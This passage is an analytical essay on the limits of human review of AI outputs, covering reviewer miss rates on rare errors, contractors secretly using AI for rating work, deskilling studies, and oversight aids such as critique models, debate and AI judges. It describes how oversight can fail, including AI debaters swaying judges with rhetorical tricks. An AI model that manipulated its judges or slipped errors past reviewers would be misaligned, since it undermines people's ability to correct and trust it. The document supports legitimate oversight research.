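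If a missed blood clot is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary second look, this harm ratio cancels out the rarity of errors in the bottom row. The reviewer should then flag outputs as readily as in the top row, and would miss only 10 percent of the errors but raise about 97 false alarms per 1,000 outputs. Many companies might find that too expensive. Those that penalise reviewers for flags a supervisor later overturns are encouraging them to flag less.

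Fewer errors still get through in total with the better AI, 7 per 1,000 instead of 49. In Wolfe's experiment, too, the miss rate rose only about fourfold while targets became 50 times rarer. A better AI would lead to more missed errors only if the miss rate rose by a larger factor than the number of errors fell. For example, if an AI went from 50 errors per 1,000 outputs to 20 while its reviewer's miss rate went from 20 percent to 60 percent, missed errors would rise from 10 to 12. That could happen after a modest improvement but not after a very large one, because a reviewer can't miss 10 errors if the AI makes fewer than 10.

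This is a poor argument against making AI more accurate, but a much better reason to doubt that reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors as errors become rarer. A company could test its reviewers on a batch in which half the outputs are wrong, find that they miss 10 percent of the errors, and then rely on them in a service where they miss 68 percent. The same caution applies to the catch rates from the emissions experiment, because more than half of the figures in the main part of the test were wrong.

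Missed errors may also become more harmful. A clinic that has come to trust its drafting system might drop other checks, such as asking patients to call if their symptoms get worse. Then each of the 7 errors could do more damage than each of the 49 did before.

Automation bias adds to the effect of rarity, and the two are hard to separate. A nurse who has approved 500 good drafts may read the next one less carefully because errors are rare, because the machine seems competent, or both. To test this, researchers could give all reviewers the same messages with the same few errors, telling half that a colleague wrote them and half that an AI did. If the reviewers who believed an AI wrote the messages missed more errors, rarity alone couldn't explain the difference.

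*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites the evidence closest to the clinic's situation, a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They did about as badly on factual errors as on omissions, which suggests that missing information isn't always harder to notice than a false statement. We can't tell from this result how much automation bias contributed, but medical training was not enough for the physicians to catch most of the errors.

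### Reviewers who hand the work to AI

Someone paid by the task, or who finds the work tedious, can save even more time by asking an AI to do it. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the MTurk workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. The study covered one writing task on one platform, months after the release of ChatGPT, so its estimate can't be applied to people who review AI outputs today.

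More recently, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who work on OpenAI's models and obtained internal documents. One document indicates that the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. All three people said that the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for it. One of the three had been fired for this and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. This person had wanted "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

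Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that it hires experts for their judgment, strictly prohibits the use of language models on projects, and immediately removes anyone it catches using them. One set of instructions, for contractors who check other contractors' work, extends the ban to Grammarly and AI translation. It also rules out AI-detection software as unreliable, so these contractors have to rely on signs such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work.

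Cox's report shows that the practice exists and that companies take it seriously, but not how common it is. One contractor said people use AI "all the time", but nobody can count those who haven't been caught. The instructions Cox quotes concern written feedback and comments, where AI use leaves traces. A reviewer who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on it leaves hardly any.

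If a rater submits an AI's answer, that might do no harm in a single case, since the AI may be more accurate than a tired rater without relevant knowledge. But the company is paying for a human opinion and getting an AI answer it could have produced itself for much less. It also loses the independence that makes it worthwhile to ask several people.

Suppose three reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors independently, so a majority vote catches 89.6 percent. Now suppose each reviewer consults the same AI on 40 percent of outputs and accepts its verdict, and the AI also catches 80 percent of errors. The majority vote then catches 86 percent of all errors, but only 47 percent of those the AI misses. If reviewers consult the model whose outputs they are grading, or a closely related one, the errors it misses are likely to be the ones the company most needed people to find.

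A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described paying no attention and either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This is probably less dangerous than it sounds, because if 5 percent of reviewers did the same, the better answer would normally still be chosen more often, and collecting more comparisons could make up for the bad choices. More comparisons could not correct a mistake that all the reviewers had copied from the same model.

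Ordinary quality checks would tend to favour reviewers who copy a model's answers. Those who consult the same model will agree with each other, answer consistently and pass any gold item that the model can solve. They will also finish early, but someone who knows that speed arouses suspicion can wait before clicking.

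## Skill loss among professionals who review AI

Unlike contractors who let a chatbot do their grading, professionals can lose practice without breaking any rule. This happens when their employer gives an AI the work they used to do and asks them to check it. Their job may be as demanding as before, and they may have plenty of time and authority to do it. Even so, experienced people may gradually lose the skills they need to check the AI's work, and newcomers may never acquire them.

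### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people control industrial plants, gave the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A company automates a plant because a machine can control it better than a person, but keeps a person there to watch the machine and take over if something goes wrong. The plant is probably behaving strangely by then, so whoever takes over needs more skill than an ordinary operator. But someone who only watches doesn't get the practice that maintains this skill. People easily recall only knowledge they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by adjusting it and seeing what happens.

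Bainbridge also pointed out that the harm would be delayed. The first people to supervise an automated plant could rely on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

The argument doesn't fully apply to AI review. Watching dials is poor practice for running a plant, but a nurse who approves drafted replies still reads patients' messages all day. The nurse just no longer works out an answer before seeing one. We should therefore expect the nurse to get worse at writing replies, but less clearly at noticing that a draft ignores a long flight the patient mentioned. To find out, researchers would have to test how well people find faults without AI after a period of working with it.

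For a long time, hardly anyone measured whether professionals lose skills when they work with AI. Natali and colleagues included 22 papers in their systematic review of AI and deskilling in medicine. Six reported interviews about people's attitudes, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known measurement of this skill loss is by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres where doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had the system on some days but not on others. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American.

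The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. If the six-point drop reflects missed adenomas, the doctors overlooked them in about 60 more patients per 1,000 (uncertainty range 16 to 105).

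The drop in the detection rate may not mean that doctors missed more adenomas, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI or go without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so a younger group of patients would have lowered the rate even if the doctors' skill hadn't changed. Budzyń and colleagues accounted for age and sex, however, and still found the odds 31 percent lower after AI was introduced.

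Workload is harder to rule out. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the doctors started using AI, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. This suggests that either they had become so much worse that the tool couldn't make up for it, or something besides the tool had changed.

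Even if AI caused the whole drop, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and skills built up over thousands of procedures would probably not fade in three months. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point something out, and searched less actively when it was off. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Switching the AI off for a few months would help to tell the two apart, since a habit should wear off quickly.

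*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it, and found only this study. Another group of endoscopists has since reported no decline in detection and no sign of deskilling. Training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

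The combined result of doctor and AI is what matters to the patient, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre imagined someone asking "who cares" about deskilling if the two together find more cancer. But a doctor who oversees the AI is there to find what it misses. If the doctor's own search gets weaker, the pair will miss more of the growths that the AI overlooks. The doctor's detection rate without AI is only a rough guide to this, because it includes many growths that the software would have caught anyway.

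### Patent lawyers without their assistant

A randomised trial can deal with many of these doubts. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms that do work for Google. Ninety of the lawyers, chosen at random, got an AI tool that could write passages, suggest changes and criticise a draft. The other 43 worked as usual.

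The lawyers wrote part of a patent application for an invented product after about ten days, and another after about 90. Those in the AI group could use the tool for both. In the test that matters most for oversight, everyone then received an AI-written application full of errors and had to correct it without AI and write five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses. Some errors were in wording that only a specialist would worry about, such as calling a part of the invention "essential", which can narrow what the patent protects.

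Lawyers at a separate firm marked everything without knowing who had used AI. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. A difference of 0.45 would put the average lawyer in the AI group ahead of about two-thirds of the control group.

| Task | Lawyers who finished (control / AI group) | Advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Draft after 10 days, with AI | 35 / 70 | 0.34 |
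| Draft after 90 days, with AI | 31 / 67 | 0.38 |
| Correcting a faulty draft without AI, senior lawyers | 22 / 45 | 0.45 |
| Correcting a faulty draft without AI, junior lawyers | 7 / 17 | none on average |

The tool improved the junior lawyers' drafts more than those of the seniors, who had at least seven years' experience, but only the seniors did better after it was taken away. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (2026) reports that among the juniors, the AI group had more strong scores and more low ones. In Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, David Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". His explanation, which the trial didn't test, is that only lawyers who already understood the work well could use the tool to improve that understanding.

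After three months of using AI, the seniors were, if anything, better at finding faults when working without it, which counts against a simple reading of Bainbridge. But they were still drafting patents, with a tool that criticised their drafts. Deciding whether each criticism is right may give a lawyer good practice at judging drafts, which someone who approves finished documents all day may not get.

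The result for juniors is much weaker than the headlines suggest. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the paper, notes that only 24 juniors took the test without AI, seven of them in the control group. I calculate that with groups that small, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the juniors may have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. Seven people are also too few to show how widely scores normally vary, so the wider spread is more a reason for another trial than a finding. The same rough calculation for the seniors gives a margin of about 0.5, slightly more than their gain, although comparing lawyers within the same firm may have made the paper's estimate more precise.

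The trial was smaller than intended. The plan registered in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) allowed for up to 350 lawyers. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 91 of the 133 lawyers in the trial completed everything. The completion rates were almost the same in both groups, at 67 and 69 percent, so dropouts are less of a concern than the small numbers. The plan also had the lawyers edit sample drafts near the start as well as at the end, which would have shown whether individuals improved, but they did this only at the end.

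Google built the tool, paid for the study and employed six of its seven authors. The AI group had access to training materials on using the tool for patents, which could account for part of the seniors' gain. The markers judged the overall quality of the corrections, so the scores don't measure how many errors each lawyer missed.

### Learning something new with AI

The juniors in the patent trial already had some experience, but in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested people who were learning something new. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library and gave a random half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the half who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill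 a reviewer needs. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who had it write everything, or kept asking it to fix their errors, learned little. Those who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored about as well on the quiz as people without AI. But the programmers chose their own approach. The more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions, and might have done well anyway.

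Four law professors at the University of Minnesota expected to find the same problem among law students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* names them as Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz describes the trial, which they ran in autumn 2025 with second- and third-year students. It took three hours and had four stages:

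1. Students read a set of legal materials and wrote a summary of the rules in them. A random half used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.
2. Everyone answered multiple-choice questions about the materials without AI.
3. Everyone wrote a memo applying the rules to a new case, again without AI.
4. Everyone used AI to revise the memo.

Students who had used AI in the first stage did better in the third, although the professors had predicted that they would do worse because they wouldn't have absorbed the rules. These students had also written better summaries, and their advantage in the memos disappeared once the professors took the quality of the summaries into account. Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rules, and that they kept this understanding when they no longer had AI.

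Both experiments measured learning within hours, yet their results point in opposite directions. The most obvious difference is that the Minnesota professors in effect made their students review the AI's work, by telling them to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask the AI about anything unclear. The programmers were free to let the AI do the thinking, and many did. The students had also spent at least a year learning how to read legal materials, so they may have been better able to question a summary. A trial that gave only some students the careful instructions would show how much the instructions matter.

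Other research also suggests that AI can teach. The novices in He and colleagues' lung-scan study kept what they had learned with AI when they worked without it. *Coach not crutch* (2025) found that AI assistance could improve people's own writing.

In the final stage at Minnesota, students whose memos had been weak improved them with AI, but those whose memos had been strong made them worse, which is more worrying for reviewers. Schwarcz suspects that these students were tired, had only about 20 minutes, and let the AI make subtle changes that blurred their meaning. That is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear even without AI. Some strong memos score well partly by luck, so the students who wrote the strongest memos would on average score lower next time, and those who wrote the weakest would score higher. Since everyone used AI at this stage, there was no comparison group to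 show how large that effect was.

Schwarcz cautions that the main result shows only that students learned one set of rules well enough to use them an hour or two later. Law schools want students to learn how to master any set of rules, and the trial couldn't test whether years of AI use would weaken that ability. Schwarcz still considers this a serious risk and is wary of letting first-year students use AI too early.

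### Where the next reviewers will come from

If AI does the work that beginners used to learn from, organisations may eventually run short of people who can check the AI's work. Tate and Yang argue in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that this is already a danger. Their article draws on a panel discussion with people from industry and on conversations with organisations, so it is best read as a collection of warnings from practitioners.

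They describe a new division of labour in which people with no expertise in a subject use AI to produce a convincing 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. They say the writer used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer 20, but the reviewer now does more than 80.

Reviewers are overloaded by the number of reports, which the percentages don't measure. If writing a report takes two hours instead of 40 and reviewing it still takes ten, the reviewer's share of the total time rises from 20 to 83 percent, although the reviewer works no longer than before. But the writer can now produce 20 reports in those 40 hours, and reviewing them would take 200 hours. Tate and Yang say that some reviewers cope by letting things go.

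In the organisations Tate and Yang spoke with, experts under this pressure were burning out and leaving. They fear that junior staff, who trust AI-generated work more, will replace these experts and sign it off quickly. Tate and Yang also say that organisations are dismissing junior staff or not hiring them. One senior manager at a multinational wanted to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

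Junior lawyers traditionally learn by writing a memo, getting a senior lawyer's corrections and rewriting it, as Cline (2026) explains. If an AI writes the memo, the senior lawyer can correct it without involving a junior. The firm still gets a good memo, but no junior has learned to write or correct one. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary for Brookings, argues that this could remove the conditions for building expertise for a whole generation.

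A shortage of this kind would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 200 senior members, of whom 5 percent leave each year. Ten juniors join each year and take seven years to become senior, so the number of seniors stays at 200. If employers halve their hiring today, the number of seniors doesn't change for seven years, because the juniors already in training keep qualifying. Seven years after that, about 170 seniors remain. If hiring stays the same but burnout doubles the rate at which seniors leave, the number starts falling at once and reaches about 148 in seven years. On these invented figures, overloading current experts does harm sooner than training too few new ones, and it would also remove the people who correct the juniors' memos.

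Whether 170 or 148 experts is too few depends on how much there is to check. Better AI might make so few serious errors that a smaller number of experts could cope, or it might produce so much more work that 200 would not be enough. Neither Tate and Yang's panel nor the arithmetic is enough to settle this. We would need figures on how many juniors firms hire, what work they do, and how well they can find errors a few years later.

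### When AI use helps or harms a reviewer

The evidence so far suggests that AI tends to build people's ability to review when they use it to understand the work, for instance by checking its output against sources or arguing with its criticisms, and tends to prevent learning when they hand over the part they need to learn. The Minnesota students and the more inquisitive programmers fit this pattern, and the senior patent lawyers may too. But the evidence rests partly on comparisons between people who chose for themselves how to use AI.

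Experience probably helps, since an expert can check the AI against what they already know. I doubt it is necessary, given how much the novices in He and colleagues' study learned. But those novices were in a training programme, and a junior employee with a deadline may have little reason to ask the AI why an answer is right.

For people who are already skilled, the short-term evidence is mildly reassuring. The senior lawyers kept their ability to find faults through three months of regular AI use and may have improved it. The Polish doctors may have got worse, but workload and habit could explain much of the apparent decline. Both groups still did much of the work themselves: the doctors handled the camera and the lawyers drafted. None of these studies followed professionals who had stopped doing the work and only approved what an AI had done, as the clinic's nurse does and as Bainbridge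 had in mind.

The more alarming claims about that situation are forecasts. The World Economic Forum article argues that human oversight "quietly depreciates" as AI takes over more tasks, and that better AI therefore weakens oversight. Gan and Gan's model predicts something similar under its own assumptions. Both forecasts reasonably extend Bainbridge's argument, but they describe changes over years, and the longest study here followed people for about three months. The senior lawyers had at least seven years of experience, which seems to have helped them, and no one who started work with today's AI has been working that long.

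## Whether audits, expert tiers and AI assistance make up for lost skill

An employer can act on the errors its reviewers miss without knowing how fast they are losing skill. It can test them with known errors, pass hard cases to experts, trust some reviewers more than others, give reviewers AI help or replace them with AI. The fourth premise of the deskilling argument is that none of this makes up for the lost skill. That is hard to test as a single claim because reviewers miss errors for different reasons. A remedy that keeps a tired reviewer alert won't help one who doesn't know that a swollen calf can be a sign of a blood clot.

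### Gold items, planted errors and audits

A company can test reviewers by mixing gold items, outputs with known answers, into their ordinary work. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks, which is to set the number of gold items each person gets to the square root of the number of answers they provide. Someone who reviews 400 outputs would get 20. If all 20 contained errors, reviewer A from the earlier example would catch about 16 and reviewer B about six, so the company could easily tell them apart. If only 5 percent contained errors, as in A and B's ordinary work, there would be one error among the 20, and the company would learn almost nothing about who misses errors.

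Gold items mostly restore attention, particularly if reviewers see immediately how they did. In the face-labelling task, Hettiachchi and colleagues got the best results by testing people repeatedly and giving warnings and bonuses based on their scores, which made the boxes 7.5 percent more accurate than without feedback. But workers may learn to recognise reused gold items, and feedback on particular examples can bias people towards those examples.

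The expertise in gold items has to come from the people who write them. An item about a swollen calf would expose raters who prefer the reassuring answer, but only if someone who knew that swelling can be a sign of a blood clot thought to include it. If the company's answer to a gold item is wrong, the company penalises reviewers who get it right, which leaves them with less discretion than before.

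Planted errors may also differ from real ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder to find, than real bugs that other contractors had already reported. But that comparison leaves out real bugs that nobody had reported, so a reviewer's miss rate on planted errors could be higher or lower than their miss rate in ordinary work.

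An expert has to recheck a random sample of finished work to find errors that no one foresaw. Such an audit directly corrects few errors. If every 1,000 outputs contain ten errors that take expertise to see, and the expert rechecks 5 percent of the outputs, the sample will include about one of those errors for every 2,000 outputs produced. But a single error may reveal a gap in the instructions that has misled every reviewer, and the company can then fix the instructions for all of them.

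### Sending hard cases to experts

An organisation with few experts can have ordinary reviewers handle routine outputs and pass on the rest. The weakness is that ordinary reviewers have to recognise the hard cases. If they recognise 30 percent of dangerous answers as needing a doctor, and the doctor catches 90 percent of those, together they stop 27 percent of all dangerous answers. A perfect doctor would raise that only to 30 percent. Google's 2024 rule change made its raters less likely to skip specialised answers, which would tend to reduce the share of dangerous answers passed to experts.

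A company can instead let an AI system choose which cases humans review, based on how confident it is. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. The checker judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the raters were right 71.3 percent of the time and the checker 60.5 percent. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

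This did not carry over well to other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of questions and a small model, GPT-5-mini. Sending people the questions on which the model was unsure raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. On three sets that involved spotting deception, which come closest to safety work, its confidence did not help identify those questions at all.

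Both studies sent the uncertain cases to members of the public, so they don't show what would happen if specialists reviewed those cases. But they do show that when an AI judge is confidently wrong, its mistakes won't reach the experts, just as an overconfident rater's wouldn't.

### Trusting some reviewers more than others

A company can also keep everyone's judgments but weight them differently, as *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* does for RLHF. A simple version gives each vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of similar questions the reviewer gets right. A doctor who is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.2 and a layperson who is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 0.4, so one doctor can outvote five laypeople.

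Suppose three of ten reviewers are doctors who choose the blunt answer about the calf, and the other seven are laypeople who choose the warm one. The warm answer wins a simple vote by seven to three, but with these weights the blunt answer wins by 6.6 to 2.8.

However, the company has to know each reviewer's p for this kind of question. If it tested everyone on easy gold items and all ten scored 90 percent, they would all have the same weight and the warm answer would win again. Weighting can make use of expertise that some reviewers already have, but it can't help if none of them recognises the clot.

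### Help from an AI assistant

Raters who lack knowledge or time might do better if an AI did some of the research for them. In a talk on Google DeepMind's early work, *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers explained that assistance may raise raters' average accuracy but still make them less accurate than they would be alone when the assistant is wrong.

Jain and colleagues measured this on the 280 sentences their checker was unsure about, by showing different groups of raters different parts of its report. Unaided raters judged 69.3 percent of the sentences correctly. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were about 86 percent accurate when the AI was right, compared with 71 percent for unaided raters. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was not clearly higher.

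Raters who saw only search results and quotations from web pages were 79 percent accurate when the AI was right, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73.3 percent. A majority vote of raters with this kind of help, combined with the AI's own verdicts on the sentences where its confidence was high, was right 91.3 percent of the time. Raters given quotations don't have to search for evidence, but they still have to judge it themselves. Another kind of research help, the lists of points to look into in *Confirmation bias*, made no difference.

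The benefit also didn't last. When Jain and colleagues later went back to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues attributed the improvement to practice. Some of it may also have come from taking more time, since the raters averaged 13 sentences an hour across the later experiments, down from 25 in the first. Either way, a company might get much of an assistant's benefit by keeping its raters and not rushing them.

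Xu and colleagues tried two other kinds of help on the questions that were hardest for their model. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28 to 38 percent, about the same as the model's own. Most of the gain came on questions the model had answered correctly.

They also had the model split each question into smaller ones and give people the parts it was unsure about. This seemed to help with looking up facts and with questions about long texts, although the numbers were small. It didn't help with the deception tasks. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Any company that divides up a review job runs the same risk, because the most important question may not be included in any of the parts.

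### Critique models

A critique model reads another model's output and lists possible faults for the reviewer to consider. At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues trained one called CriticGPT to find bugs in code and tested it on real work from the company's RLHF programme. They compared it with contractors from the pool that helped to train ChatGPT, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs.

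McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also lacked the necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular code library, and some bugs were hard to spot. So the critic seems to have made up for limits in both the attention and the expertise of people who were under much less time pressure than most raters.

When contractors saw the critic's comments, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone. But they didn't catch more real bugs than the critic. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. They helped mainly by recognising when a reported bug wasn't real, which takes some knowledge of code.

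An AI critic can also pick out answers that need a second review. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rerated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that much only 6 percent of the time. This comparison makes the critiques look more helpful than they were, because CriticGPT had already selected the suspicious answers and some people may have simply deferred to it. But the selection is itself useful, because it can flag answers in which the first reviewer noticed nothing wrong.

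### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is equally capable. A rater who reads only the warm answer about the calf might never think of a clot. In a debate, the other side would bring it up, and the rater would only have to decide whether it mattered.

Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after using a single adviser. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

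In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while the single adviser again did not improve it. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, and 57.6 percent appears to represent 53 correct judges out of 92, so accuracy after debate was still not clearly better than chance.

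Combining judges' votes improved accuracy. Majority voting was right 62.5 percent of the time, and giving more weight to confident judges raised that to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Individual judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but they gave only 28 percent of the verdicts. A company might accept those verdicts and send the others to an expert.

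A debater might also win by exploiting the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30 percent of people could tell which side had used a trick.

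The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical trick might be less effective. But nobody had trained these debaters to win over human judges, and debaters trained to do so might find better tricks. Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. I'd be cautious about that result, because there were only four stories and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier.

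*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that experiments on debate often use judges who lack decisive evidence. In earlier research that Carro and colleagues review, debate helps when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't, but without that advantage it does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### Do the judges need skill?

Many of the judges in these debates moved towards the right answer even though they were not experts in the subject. If debate worked well enough, a developer would not need a doctor for many questions about sore legs. So far, accuracy has been 58 to 70 percent, which is much too low for that.

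Following an argument is also a skill. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, while everyone else chose it 63 percent of the time. People who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Careful readers may spot manipulation and cite physical evidence anyway, and physical evidence may have been more useful in some stories than in others. None of these experiments tested the skill directly by training some judges to weigh evidence and comparing them with untrained judges.

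The judges also had better conditions than many raters. Those in the COVID-19 study spent about 11 minutes on each claim and could question the debaters. Liu and colleagues paid judges the equivalent of $18 an hour, added a bonus for the right verdict, and required them to spend a minimum time on each speech. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI reports and gave them no chance to ask questions, accuracy did not improve.

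Debate therefore looks like a partial substitute for expertise, but it still needs attention and probably some discretion.

### Replacing reviewers with AI

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and on many tasks it does better than ordinary raters. GPT-5-mini beat the majority vote of the human raters in Xu and colleagues' study by 19 points. Several of the AI models that Carro and colleagues tested were right about 85 percent of the time or more before seeing any debate, far more often than people were after seeing one. A company that replaces hurried, untrained raters with a good AI judge may well get better labels on questions like these.

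AI judges have their own biases, however, and every copy of a judge has the same ones. In guidance from October 2026, summarised in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google warned that AI judges may favour longer answers, tidy formatting and the outputs of related models, and may change their verdict when the same two answers appear in a different order. Google recommends checking whether a judge gives the same output the same score each time, whether it agrees with human experts, and whether different models agree.

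A lenient AI judge, like a lenient human reviewer, can look accurate when most outputs are fine. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether AI can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. In an extreme case, Llama 3.3, an older open model, accepted every proposal that experts considered sound, but also 94.6 percent of the unsound ones. If only 5 percent of proposals were unsound, it would be right 95.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the careful reviewer A. Google therefore recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. With a stricter prompt, Llama 3.3 caught 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals, but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

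Judging research on AI safety seems to be especially difficult for AI. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored research proposals, and AI models then picked the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it may have been little better than guessing.

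Fable 5 matched the experts on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. That would mean it matched them on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in such pairs, models focus too much on how well each proposal answers the question.

The experts' labels aren't proof of which research would succeed. Before the experts discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53 percent. It rose to 68 percent after they had talked through their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the experts' strong preferences. Limiting the test to clear differences in score raised agreement to 77 percent. Some disagreements arose only because someone had misread a proposal. Even these experts needed time and discussion with a colleague before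 their labels were good enough to test a model.

### Why AI judges still need human labels

One AI judge can check another, but Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones, so their agreement may reflect shared mistakes. Calderon and colleagues propose comparing a model with at least three human annotators on 50 to 100 examples before replacing people with it. At least one model passed their test on nine of ten datasets, so a fairly small amount of human annotation may be enough to justify using AI for much more of it.

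A sample of 100 outputs is too small to measure how often reviewers miss rare errors. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, the sample will contain about five errors. To measure a miss rate of around 30 percent to within ten percentage points, a company would need about 80 errors. Experts would have to read about 1,600 outputs, carefully enough to find nearly every error in them.

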